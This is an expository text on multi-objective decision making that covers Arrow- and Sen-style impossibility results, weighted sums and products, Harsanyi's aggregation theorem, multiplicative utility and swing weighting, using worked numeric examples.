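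Adding 10 to the second objective's scores raises all three sums equally, so A still has the largest sum. But the products become 110, 84 and 65.25, so A now has the largest product too. This happens because the product depends on proportional changes. Moving from A to B originally quadrupled the second score, which more than offset a 40% fall in the first. After the change, the second score rises only from 11 to 14, which is too little to offset that fall.

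A designer who adds scores therefore needs a reason for the relative size of the units, and one who multiplies them needs a reason for each zero. Ranking options by their minimum score is sensitive to both choices, since changing the unit or zero of one objective alone can change the ranking. Applying the same order-preserving change to every score leaves the ranking intact, as in the last two rows.

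### Why measuring each objective well is not enough

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities make differences in utility within each objective meaningful, but Sen proved that this is not enough to avoid Arrow's result. If the designer can change the unit and zero of each objective separately, no rule meets Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, when there are at least three options.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short argument for why the extra information doesn't help. Suppose A scores (10, 1) on two objectives and B scores (6, 4). Multiplying the second objective's scores by 133 and subtracting 132 leaves A's score at 1 but raises B's to 400. This changes only the unit and zero, so the rule must rank A and B as it did before. A change of this kind can turn any two different scores on an objective into any other two in the same order.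 When a rule compares two options, it can therefore use only which one does better on each objective, which a ranking already shows.

A third option, C, would make the gap between A and B informative. On the second objective, C is half a point above B, which is one-sixth of that gap, and changing the unit or zero doesn't alter the fraction. But Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids the rule from using such facts, because it must compare A and B without using information about C.

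The economist Paul Samuelson had conjectured that the impossibility would also hold if both the individual preferences and the overall preference were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for continuous rules, meaning roughly those where small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the result. Without continuity the conjecture is false. But discontinuous rules are of little use to a designer whose scores contain measurement errors, since a tiny error could greatly change the result.

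Giving up independence is more practical. For example, a designer can rescale each objective so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. This makes the units comparable by assumption, but adding a bad option can then change the order of the good ones.

### What each rule requires

The next table lists what different kinds of information permit. Leximin, in the third row, refines the minimum. It compares the worst scores first, then the second-worst if those tie, and so on. It therefore ranks (4, 9) above (4, 5), while the minimum ranks them equally.

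| Meaningful information | Changes that must not matter | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Order within each objective | Any order-preserving change to each objective separately | Following one objective |
| Gaps within each objective | Separate changes of unit and zero | Following one objective |
| Levels across objectives | The same order-preserving change to every objective | Minimum, leximin, or the score at another fixed position |
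| Gaps across objectives | A common change of unit and separate changes of zero | Weighted sums |
| Levels and gaps across objectives | A common change of unit and zero | Sums, minimum, leximin, and sums weighted by position from worst to best |
| Ratios within each objective | Separate changes of unit, with zeros fixed | Weighted products of positive scores |
| Ratios across objectives | A common change of unit, with zeros fixed | Power means, including the plain sum |

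The theorems behind the table also assume conditions such as weak Pareto and, in some cases, continuity or equal treatment of the objectives.

**Levels.** Roberts proved in 1980 that if only levels are comparable, a rule has to judge each option by the score of a single objective. The rule may pick that objective by name, by its position among the option's scores, or by some combination of the two. If the rule must treat all objectives equally, it can pick only by position, such as the worst, best or middle score. If lower positions must also count for at least as much as higher ones, the rule has to use the worst score. Equal treatment is less objectionable here than it sounds, because the scale can express importance. A designer can decide that a moderate safety problem is as bad as a terrible paint job and give both a 1.

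In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that if gaps on one objective can be compared with gaps on another, the only rules left are weighted sums. With equal treatment, only the plain sum remains, and John Milnor found a simple proof. For example, options that score (10, 1) and (7, 4) both total 11. Equal treatment allows the first option to be rewritten as (1, 10) and the second as (4, 7). Because each objective's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 1 from both scores on the first objective and 7 from both scores on the second, which leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). These are the same scores in a different order, so the options tie.

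Comparing options with unequal totals takes one more step. A totals 11 and B totals 10. Taking half a point off each of A's scores gives (9.5, 0.5), which totals 10 and so ties with B. A is better than this reduced version on both objectives, so A beats B.

Knowing which gaps are larger is not enough to calculate a sum. Suppose that moving from design *y* to design *x* improves safety but makes cost and speed worse, and that the gain in safety is larger than either loss alone. It may still be smaller than the two losses together. Roberts proves that if a rule can use only the order of the gaps between the two options being compared, and no objective is a dictator, the rule must add up two objectives with equal weight and ignore all the others. A third design, *z*, can solve this problem. If *z* is better than *y* on cost by exactly as much as *y* is better than *x* on speed, the two losses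 together equal the cost gap between *z* and *x*, which the decider can compare with the gain in safety. Roberts observes that the standard theorems about sums implicitly rely on other options in this way, despite the independence condition.

Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that when both levels and gaps can be compared across objectives, a few more conditions leave only leximin and the plain sum, though they don't settle how the sum breaks ties. There must be at least three objectives, and the rule must treat them equally, respect Pareto dominance and not always favour the higher-scoring of two objectives in a conflict. When comparing two options, it must also ignore any objective on which they tie.

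Even without these extra conditions, the rules in this row must accept the same rate of compensation for a large imbalance as for a small one. In an example from Roberts, a rule ranks (10, 10) equal to (8, 14). Because changes of unit and zero must not affect the ranking, the rule must also rank (9, 12) and (6, 18) equal to (10, 10), although the imbalance in (6, 18) is four times that in (9, 12). A designer who would trade away a little safety at this rate, but would demand proportionally more for a large loss, needs scores with a fixed zero.

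**Ratios.** Weight, cost and failure rate all have natural zeros, so it makes sense to say that one design weighs twice as much as another. If all the objectives share such a scale, the designer can use a power mean, which raises each score to a chosen power *r*, averages the results and takes the *r*th root. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem that singles out this family for positive powers, with a separate multiplier for any negative scores. With *r* = 1, the rule is equivalent to the plain sum and picks A. With *r* = 1/2, it picks B, which explains the last row of the earlier table. Powers between 0 and 1 give more weight to improvements in low scores. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism when the scores measure people's welfare. Negative powers also pass the test if all scores are positive. At *r* = −5 the rule picks C, and as *r* falls further the rule approaches the minimum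 score.

If each objective has its own unit and a fixed zero, the weighted product still makes sense. Changing an objective's unit multiplies its scores by a constant, which adds a constant to their logarithms. The logarithms therefore have fixed units and arbitrary zeros, the conditions that lead to weighted sums. A weighted sum of logarithms ranks options in the same way as a product in which each score is raised to the power of its weight. Tsui and Weymark (1997) study scales of this kind in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*.

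A designer who uses the product therefore doesn't have to choose units, but still has to choose weights, which are the exponents on the scores. If the first score has an exponent of 3 and the second an exponent of 1, the products are 1,000 for A, 864 for B and about 410 for C, so A wins.

The product also doesn't work for negative scores, since (−2, −3) has a larger product than (1, 5) even though both its scores are lower. The best-known version, the Nash product, comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It measures each person's utility from what that person would get if the bargaining failed. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that their definition ranks only options that leave everyone above that point.

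Blackorby and Bossert show that rules that add exponential penalties, known as the Kolm–Pollak rules, suit scales on which the common zero is arbitrary but the unit is not. Suppose a designer assigns each score *s* a penalty of e^(−*s*) and chooses the option with the lowest total. B wins with a total of 0.0208, against 0.0222 for C. If the designer doubles every score on both objectives, C wins, although the choices under the sum, the product and the minimum would not change.

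Some rules also require very little information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a head-count rule, used for measuring poverty, that depends only on who is below a threshold. Applied to objectives, it counts how many requirements an option fails and uses one fixed objective to break ties. If each score must be at least 4, A fails one requirement and B and C fail none, so B wins if the first objective breaks the tie. Engineers do something similar when they check designs against a list of specifications. The disadvantage is that missing a requirement slightly counts as much as missing it by a wide margin.

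### Grades

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed giving options grades, such as "good" or "poor", instead of ranks or utilities. The simplest form of their idea is median grading, which lists an option's grades from highest to lowest and takes the middle one. Suppose three of Gaertner's designs receive these grades:

| Design | Weight | Power/weight | Cost | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
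| D1 | excellent | terrible | poor | poor |
| D2 | acceptable | good | terrible | **acceptable** |
| D4 | terrible | poor | acceptable | poor |

The grades are consistent with the rankings that produced a majority cycle, but the medians put D2 first and leave D1 and D4 tied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. It meets the independence condition because a design's median depends only on its own grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting.

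Median grading needs comparable levels, as do the other rules that judge an option by the score at a fixed position, even though grades contain no information about the size of gaps. Balinski and Laraki insist that the judges share a common language of grades. Suppose that whoever grades cost is more generous and raises all three cost grades by two steps. D1's cost becomes good, D2's acceptable and D4's excellent. Every objective still ranks the designs as before, but D1's median is now good and D2's is still acceptable, so D1 wins.

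Morreau proved in 2016 that if judges may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. This is a serious problem when a safety engineer and an accountant grade different objectives separately. It is a smaller problem when one person grades everything, although that person still has to decide which costs and weights count as equally "good". Median grading also discards a lot of information. In the table, D2 wins despite its terrible cost, and would still win however high that cost was. With only two objectives, there is no middle grade.

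### Are objectives easier to compare than people?

Arrow thought that comparing different people's utilities was meaningless. Those who make such comparisons often rely on thought experiments, such as asking whether it would be better to be oneself in one situation or someone else in another. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept that thoughtful observers can disagree about the answers.

One person with several objectives has an easier task, because they can state how much of one objective they would trade for another. If they are indifferent between options scoring (6, 4) and (8, 3), then in that region one point on the second objective is worth two points on the first. Doubling the second objective's scores makes the units match, and B then has the higher sum. *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (Scott and Antonsson, 1999) argues that the theorem applies to engineering design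 only indirectly, and this ability to state trade-offs is probably the best reason to agree.

Trade-offs are themselves overall preferences, so this method works only if the decider is sure of some comparisons before applying the rule. A tenant may know how much extra rent a quieter bedroom is worth without being able to rank ten flats that differ in rent, noise, size and distance from work. A weighted sum can extend the easy judgement to the hard ones only if the trade-off is the same whatever the flat is like, but the tenant may well care less about noise once a flat is fairly quiet.

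Trade-offs also compare differences rather than levels. They don't show whether a reservoir's flood protection is currently better or worse than its power output, and the minimum rule requires that kind of comparison. The designer can make it possible by measuring each objective as a percentage of a target, but the result then depends on how ambitious each target is. The minimum rule's comparisons are therefore harder to justify than those behind a weighted sum, even though the rule looks cautious and seems to avoid setting weights.

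### Incommensurable objectives

People often call two objectives incommensurable when no common unit measures both. In Sen's framework, this means the decider can change the unit of each objective separately. A rule can still combine such objectives. Power and weight have no common unit, yet engineers routinely divide one by the other. Among Gaertner's designs, D3 has the highest power-to-weight ratio whether the engineer uses kilograms or pounds. The ratio is a weighted product in which weight has an exponent of −1, and it works because both quantities have natural zeros. If the zeros are arbitrary as well, Sen's impossibility result applies. The designer then has to rank the options by one objective, use information about other options, or leave some options unranked.

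In many cases, the trade-off is known only roughly. In Sen's example, the emperor Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost in total, even if nobody can say how much less. Sen proposed ranking one option above another only if it has the higher total under every trade-off compatible with what is known.

Suppose a decider is sure only that a point on the second objective is worth between 2 and 3.5 points on the first. If it is worth *k* points, the totals are 10 + *k* for A, 6 + 4*k* for B and 4.5 + 4.5*k* for C. B and C both beat A throughout the range, but B beats C only when *k* is below 3. The decider can therefore reject A but cannot rank B against C. As the range widens to include every positive *k*, fewer pairs of options can be ranked, until the only rankings left are those given by Pareto dominance.

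The choice between B and C depends on why the trade-off is imprecise. Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones for which information is missing. Missing information can be estimated. If every value of *k* from 2 to 3.5 is equally likely, its average is 2.75, and B has the higher expected total, 17 to C's 16.875. Roberts defends the Borda count on similar grounds. Someone who wants to maximise total utility but knows only the rankings has no reason to expect one step in a ranking to be larger than another, so they can count all steps equally.

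If the objectives are truly incommensurable within that range, no value of *k* is correct, and the average has no basis. B and C are then incomparable in the sense described earlier. If C's second score rises from 4.5 to 4.6, B is still ahead when *k* is below 2.5, and C is still ahead when *k* is above it. The decider has good reason to reject A, but the scores give no reason to choose between B and C.

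## When must the overall utility be a weighted sum?

A designer who can compare gaps on one objective with gaps on another, and who accepts Arrow-style conditions such as independence of irrelevant alternatives, has to use a weighted sum. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) derives the same formula from premises about lotteries instead. His theorem needs only one fixed set of preferences, so Hurley's objection about criteria that could not have ranked the options differently does not affect it.

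### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi was thinking of people, but Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to one agent's competing interests as well. With objectives in place of people, the premises are:

- Each objective comes with a ranking of lotteries that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so with a utility function.
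- The overall ranking of lotteries meets the same conditions.
- All the rankings use the same probabilities.
- Pareto indifference: if two lotteries are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall.

The theorem says that the overall utility *U* must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities plus a constant:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*

The constant does not affect any choice, and the weights are the same for every option. The premise about probabilities is easy to meet for a single decision-maker, who has only one set of beliefs, but Pitis notes that the theorem fails for people whose beliefs differ.

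To see why it holds, suppose there are two objectives and some outcomes have the utilities (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The zero of the overall utility is arbitrary, so we can set the overall utility of (0, 0) to 0. Call the overall utility of (1, 0) *w*₁ and that of (0, 1) *w*₂.

Option B in the first example has utilities (6, 4). A lottery with a 10% chance of (6, 4) and a 90% chance of (0, 0) has an expected utility of 0.6 on the first objective and 0.4 on the second. A lottery with a 60% chance of (1, 0) and a 40% chance of (0, 1) has the same expected utilities, so the two lotteries are equally good overall by Pareto indifference. Since the overall ranking follows expected utility, 0.1 × *U*(6, 4) must equal 0.6*w*₁ + 0.4*w*₂. Multiplying by ten gives *U*(6, 4) = 6*w*₁ + 4*w*₂, which is a weighted sum.

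The same procedure works for any other outcome, though negative utilities need a slightly different mixture. For example, an even chance of (−1, 2) or (1, 0) has expected utilities of 0 and 1, the same as getting (0, 1) for certain, so *U*(−1, 2) must be −*w*₁ + 2*w*₂. The three reference outcomes don't need these particular utilities, as long as they don't lie on a straight line. If every available outcome lies on one line, the two utilities carry the same information and the decider needs only one of them. With *n* objectives, the proof uses *n* + 1 reference outcomes.

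The premises exclude the product rule, for example. The two lotteries are equally good on each objective, but someone who maximises the expected product prefers the first. They give the first a value of 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 and the second a value of 0, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a product of 0.

The assumptions so far allow a weight to be zero or negative. Pitis allows this deliberately, because a group may be indifferent apart from one sociopath, whose preference the group may want to reverse. The strong Pareto condition rules out both zero and negative weights. It adds that a lottery is better overall if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Since (1, 0) is better than (0, 0) on the first objective and equal on the second, *w*₁ must be positive, and *w*₂ must be positive by the same argument. A weaker condition, that a lottery at least as good on every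 objective is at least as good overall, rules out negative weights but not zero ones.

Even with the strong condition, the weights can be hard to interpret when objectives overlap. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives an example in which one utility is a combination of two others. Suppose a flat's comfort score is its warmth score plus its quiet score. Giving all three a weight of 1 produces the same totals as giving warmth and quiet weights of 3 and comfort a weight of −1. Someone who saw only the second set might conclude that the tenant dislikes comfort.

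### One decider's attitude to risk

People have preferences between lotteries, but it is less obvious what it means for an objective such as cost or safety to have them. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa avoided this difficulty by starting with one decision maker's preferences over whole outcomes and asking when those preferences can be split into separate utilities. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) summarises Keeney and Raiffa's results.

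An objective is utility independent of the others if the decision maker's preferences between lotteries on it do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Suppose a tenant prefers a guaranteed 30-minute commute to an equal chance of 10 or 60 minutes. If this and all other preferences between lotteries on commuting time stay the same whatever the rent, commuting time is utility independent of rent and has its own utility function.

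Utility independence alone doesn't make the overall utility a weighted sum. Bacchus and Grove give the example of a person who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. This person always prefers a higher chance of health, whether rich or poor, and a higher chance of wealth, whether well or ill, so each objective is utility independent of the other. But health adds 2 to this person's utility when they are poor and 4 when they are rich, whereas in a weighted sum it would add the same amount in both cases.

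If every group of objectives is utility independent of the rest, only two forms are possible. One is the additive form:

*U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*u*ₙ

The other is the multiplicative form:

1 + *KU* = (1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂) … (1 + *Kk*ₙ*u*ₙ)

In both, each utility runs from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and so does *U*. The constant *k*₁ is the overall utility of an outcome that is best on the first objective and worst on all the others. *K* measures how the objectives interact. With two objectives, the multiplicative form is the same as

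*U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *Kk*₁*k*₂*u*₁*u*₂

Dividing the health and wealth utilities by 5 gives *k*₁ = 0.4 for health and *k*₂ = 0.2 for wealth. The utility of having both must be 1, so the last term must equal the remaining 0.4, which makes *K* equal to 5. A positive *K* means that each objective is worth more when the other is going well, and a negative *K* means that it is worth less. As *K* approaches 0, the multiplicative form approaches the weighted sum.

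Checking every group of objectives would be laborious, but *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) shows that only as many assumptions are needed as there are objectives. Each assumption concerns either trade-offs between two objectives or lotteries over a single objective, so a decision maker can reasonably be asked about it. Testing each objective separately is not enough, because every product of utilities may then need its own coefficient. Ten objectives would then require 1,022 constants, according to *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups* (Kirkwood, 1972), while the multiplicative form requires ten.

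The additive form needs a stronger condition, additive independence. This requires the decider to care only about the probabilities for each objective separately, not about how the objectives vary together. The person who values health and wealth does not meet this condition. Their expected utility is 2 if all four combinations are equally likely, but 2.5 if there is an even chance of having both or neither, even though health and wealth each have a 50% chance in both cases.

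### Both or neither, or exactly one

Kirkwood uses a pair of lotteries to question Harsanyi's premise. One gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the other an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). On each objective, both lotteries have an expected utility of 0.5, so Pareto indifference requires the decision maker to find them equally good.

A weighted sum requires indifference between an even chance of getting both goods or neither and an even chance of getting only one or only the other, but many decision makers would prefer one of these gambles. A company launching a product may want it to work well and to be ready for a trade fair. If a good product that misses the fair and a bad one that makes it are both nearly worthless, the company will prefer an even chance of both or neither. Someone who wants an absorbing job and an absorbing hobby may instead prefer to be sure of having exactly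 one, because one is enough to make life interesting.

In the two-objective formula, the expected utility of "both or neither" exceeds that of "exactly one" by *Kk*₁*k*₂/2. The company therefore has a positive *K*, the person with the hobby has a negative *K*, and only a decider with a *K* of 0 is indifferent. If utility independence holds, this one comparison distinguishes the additive form from the multiplicative one; otherwise, a decider has to make many such comparisons. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* derives the additive form from indifference between special pairs of gambles like this pair.

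The multiplicative form can also combine different people's utilities. Kirkwood derives either a weighted sum or the multiplicative formula for a planner who accepts two conditions. When a lottery affects only one person, the planner adopts that person's preferences. When outcomes differ only for two people, the planner's ranking depends only on those two people's utilities. *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions* (Keeney and Kirkwood, 1975) presents theorems of this kind and discusses when their conditions are appropriate. For a group, "both or neither" means that everyone gets the same result, while "exactly one" guarantees a winner and a loser. Kirkwood expects that planners will often see a difference between the two, but doesn't think either is always better.

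However, a planner who acts on this difference will sometimes overrule everybody. Suppose *U* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂, and the second lottery improves slightly, to an even chance of (1.1, 0) or (0, 1.1). It now gives each person an expected utility of 0.55, compared with 0.5 from the first. But the planner still values the first lottery at 1.5 and the second at 1.1, and so chooses the first, which both people like less. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who think equality valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject unanimity about lotteries. They would still have to explain to both people why the planner should choose the lottery that is worse for each of them in expectation.

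Unanimity is a much less compelling requirement for objectives than for people. If the company chooses "both or neither" over an alternative with slightly better odds on quality and on punctuality, it hasn't overruled anyone, because quality and punctuality are objectives rather than people.

The difference also arises because a person's utility function covers whole outcomes, so it can already reflect sympathy for a neighbour or a dislike of being the only winner. A quality score covers only quality, so if the value of quality depends on the launch date, that dependence has to appear in the overall function. Pareto indifference forbids this, so the dependence can't be represented at all.

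If each objective's utility describes the decider's own attitude to risks on that objective, Pareto indifference and additive independence are equivalent. Two lotteries that give each objective the same probability distribution also give it the same expected utility, so Pareto indifference makes the decider indifferent between them, as additive independence requires. Conversely, additive independence makes the overall utility a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities, and a weighted sum satisfies Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem therefore gives a designer no reason to add up objectives beyond additive independence itself, and the designer still has to ask whether the decider cares how the objectives vary together.

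The condition is even harder to meet if the designer uses raw scores. If the score for cost is the amount of money saved, a certain loss of £50,000 has the same expected score as an even chance of losing £100,000 or nothing, so a weighted sum treats the two as equally bad. A small firm that could not survive losing £100,000 should convert money into utility before adding the scores.

### Living with interactions

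A designer can sometimes remove an interaction by redefining the objectives. The company could merge quality and punctuality into one objective, a successful launch, and add that to its other objectives. Bacchus and Grove study a less drastic option. Suppose timing interacts with both quality and price, but quality and price do not interact once the launch date is fixed. The overall utility is then a function of quality and timing plus a function of price and timing. They prove that a graph can represent all such relationships exactly, with a point for each objective and a line between any two that interact.

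Otherwise, the decider has to estimate *K*. For two equally important objectives, Kirkwood suggests asking what probability *p* of getting (1, 1), and otherwise (0, 0), would be as good as getting (1, 0) for certain. An answer of one-half means the objectives don't interact. A lower answer means *K* is positive. This question is hard to answer precisely, and mistakes matter more as the number of objectives grows. If the answer is one-third, an option halfway up both scales has an overall utility of about 0.42. With ten equally important objectives and the same answer for each pair, an option halfway up all the scales has a utility of less than 0.06. The additive form would give 0.5 in both cases. Kirkwood therefore recommends checking how the final choice changes with the estimate.

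The multiplicative form can also reverse preferences if utilities can fall or rise without limit. In the formula *U* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂, raising *u*₁ by one point changes *U* by 1 + *u*₂. If *u*₂ is below −1, this change is negative, so doing better on the first objective makes the option worse overall. With a negative *K*, the same reversal happens at high values. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves that if the overall utility is unbounded in both directions, either preferences on some objective reverse in this way or the additive form must hold. Someone who wants more of each objective to be better in every situation then has a good reason to use a sum, provided that the independence assumptions are correct, and this reason is stronger than unanimity, at least for objectives.

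### A sum of what?

Harsanyi believed that the theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen disagreed. The theorem uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how people choose between lotteries, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well people's lives are going. John Weymark added that the sum is partly a product of notation. If we replace each utility function with another that ranks the outcomes in the same order, the formula for the same overall preference may no longer be a sum.

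Suppose that the scores of options A and B from the first example, (10, 1) and (6, 4), measure the welfare of two people, and that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the logarithm of their welfare. A planner who satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions and weights the two people equally adds the logarithms. This ranks the options by the product of their welfare scores, so the planner chooses B, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare chooses A. So the theorem does not determine whether the planner should add or multiply the welfare scores.

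Harsanyi and Sen never settled the matter. In a reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi dismissed Sen's way of speaking as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" for what was really utilitarianism. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had a good reason for doing so. Before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were not precise enough to settle whether one improvement in someone's life was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi could therefore choose to measure well-being by von Neumann–Morgenstern utility without being wrong, and the dispute is largely about words. Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports only a weighted sum of well-being, in which some people may count for more than others.

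Fleurbaey and Mongin reply to Sen with a formal argument rather than one about the meaning of words. They begin with a utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, measured without reference to lotteries. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it satisfies the expected-utility conditions and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represents the same ranking.

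If one unit of welfare moves from Bob to Alice, total welfare stays the same. The weighted sum of utilities must then stay the same too, so Alice's weighted gain in utility equals Bob's weighted loss, however well off each was to begin with. A unit of welfare must therefore always add the same amount of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for Alice, and likewise for Bob, so each person's welfare and utility scales differ only in their zero and unit. Any other planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of welfare. The full proof also assumes that the utilities are continuous and that people's welfare levels can vary separately.

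The argument is valid, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the utilitarian ranking can be extended. That assumption fails in the example with logarithms. The two people there would each prefer a certain welfare of 4 to an even chance of 1 or 9, but the gamble has the higher expected welfare, 5. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare would make both of them gamble against their will, violating unanimity. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they know of no utilitarian who would dismiss the conditions as irrelevant, though they accept that someone might find them unattractive. Peter Diamond, for instance, had questioned on grounds of fairness whether social preferences should obey the expected-utility axioms. A narrower form of Sen's doubt remains, because anyone who thinks people can reasonably be cautious with their own welfare has to deny that a utilitarian can meet both conditions.

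For objectives, Sen's argument is often stronger than Greaves's. Greaves's defence relies on the vagueness of "well-being", but kilograms and pounds sterling had exact meanings long before decision theory, and utility need not rise in proportion to them. The defence works better for objectives with no natural unit, such as the beauty of a landscape.

Designers can also use Fleurbaey and Mongin's result to test whether adding up scores fits their attitude to risk. Suppose a designer chooses between risk-free outcomes by adding up their scores, and accepts Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. If the scores can vary separately and continuously, the designer must be neutral about risk on every score. A designer who prefers a guaranteed 4 on one objective to an even chance of 1 or 9, with everything else fixed, has to give up either the plain addition or one of Harsanyi's conditions.

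### When the inputs are incomplete

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every person can rank every pair of lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this assumption. They represent each person's preference, and the overall preference, by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. A person considers one lottery at least as good as another only if it has at least as high an expected utility under every function in their set. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the person cannot rank the two.

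In this setting, suppose that whenever everyone considers one lottery at least as good as another, the overall preference ranks it at least as high. Then, under a technical condition, every overall utility function is still a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set, with no negative weights. With only Pareto indifference, the formula can add one of a person's utility functions and subtract another from the same set.

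The overall preference can be more or less complete than the inputs. In the earlier example, each objective ranked all the options, but B and C stayed unranked overall because the decider knew the trade-off between the two objectives only roughly. The overall preference can also be complete when none of the inputs is, because under the theorem, the planner can select one utility function from each set and ignore the rest.

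Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object to this freedom. Suppose some people think policy A is better than policy B and everyone else is undecided. They all agree in not thinking that B is at least as good as A, even though they do not all think A is better. Kurata and Nakamura's condition, Pareto*, requires the overall preference to respect this kind of agreement too.

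For example, suppose a planner choosing between two road routes cares equally about cost and landscape. The planner gives the worst landscape a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, but is sure only that a middling landscape has a utility between 0.3 and 0.6. One route has a certain middling landscape and a cost score of 0.5. The other has an even chance of the best or worst landscape and is slightly cheaper, with a cost score of 0.51. The risky route is better on cost, but the planner can't rank the routes on landscape, because the risky route's expected landscape utility of 0.5 falls within the range for a middling landscape.

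Danan and colleagues' theorem allows the planner to use only 0.6 as the value of the middling landscape, which makes the safe route better by 1.1 to 1.01. Pareto* forbids this, because the safe route is not at least as good as the risky one on either objective. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if some outcome is better than another under every utility function, as is the case here, Pareto* holds exactly when every combination of the inputs' utility functions has a matching weighted sum in the overall set. The planner must therefore keep both the sum that values the middling landscape at 0.6 and one that values it at 0.3, under which the risky route wins by 1.01 to 0.8. The two sums rank the routes in opposite orders, so the routes stay unranked overall.

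Pareto* also prevents the planner from discarding a utility function that everyone finds plausible, whereas Danan and colleagues' rules allow it. The protection matters more when the utilities belong to people than when they represent objectives. A government that quietly resolves its citizens' doubts for them takes a decision that belongs to them. The road planner's doubts about the landscape are the planner's own, so the planner can settle on 0.6 after another visit to the site without wronging anyone.

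## Where do the weights and scales come from?

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. Each weight works as an exchange rate between units. If a tenant gives a weight of 3 to each minute saved on the commute and 1 to each pound saved in monthly rent, the tenant will pay up to £3 a month more to save a minute. Measuring the commute in hours changes the weight from 3 to 180, although commuting hasn't become more important. People often treat weights as measures of importance instead, for example by giving safety 60% and cost 40% because safety matters more to them.

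Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a trade-off as how much a decision maker must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. Asking which objective matters more doesn't reveal this amount. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call that an "inadequately defined question" because the answer should depend on how much of each objective is at stake.

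Analysts usually rescale each objective so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 100. The weight on an objective should then reflect how much the difference between those two options matters. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the British government's guidance on policy appraisal, gives the example of buying a family car. If all the available cars are about equally safe, the weight on safety should be small, however much the family cares about safety.

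### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the decider compares specific improvements instead of judging importance. Options A, B and C score between 4.5 and 10 on the first objective and between 1 and 4.5 on the second. The decider imagines an option with the worst score on both, (4.5, 1), and picks one score to raise to its maximum. If they pick the first, the swing from 4.5 to 10 gets 100 points, and they then judge how many points the swing from 1 to 4.5 on the second is worth by comparison.

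If the answer is 90, a point on the first objective is worth 100/5.5, or about 18, and a point on the second is worth 90/3.5, or about 26. B wins with 104 points, against 100 for A and 90 for C. If the answer is 80, A wins with 100 points to B's 96. The winner changes at about 85. Few people could say with confidence whether one swing is worth 80% or 90% of another.

The British guidance therefore recommends testing other weights before settling on a result. In its example, four criteria have weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15, and the leading option beats the runner-up by 85 to 78.5. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 puts the runner-up ahead by 83 to 82.5. These calculations also assume that moving halfway from the worst option to the best on a criterion gives half the benefit of moving all the way, a simplification that ignores diminishing returns.

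For groups, Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure in which each member spreads 100 points over the objectives and people with unusual answers explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on the order of the weights, then averages everyone's numbers within that order. If some disagreement remains, the analysts check whether it would change the decision, and often it wouldn't.

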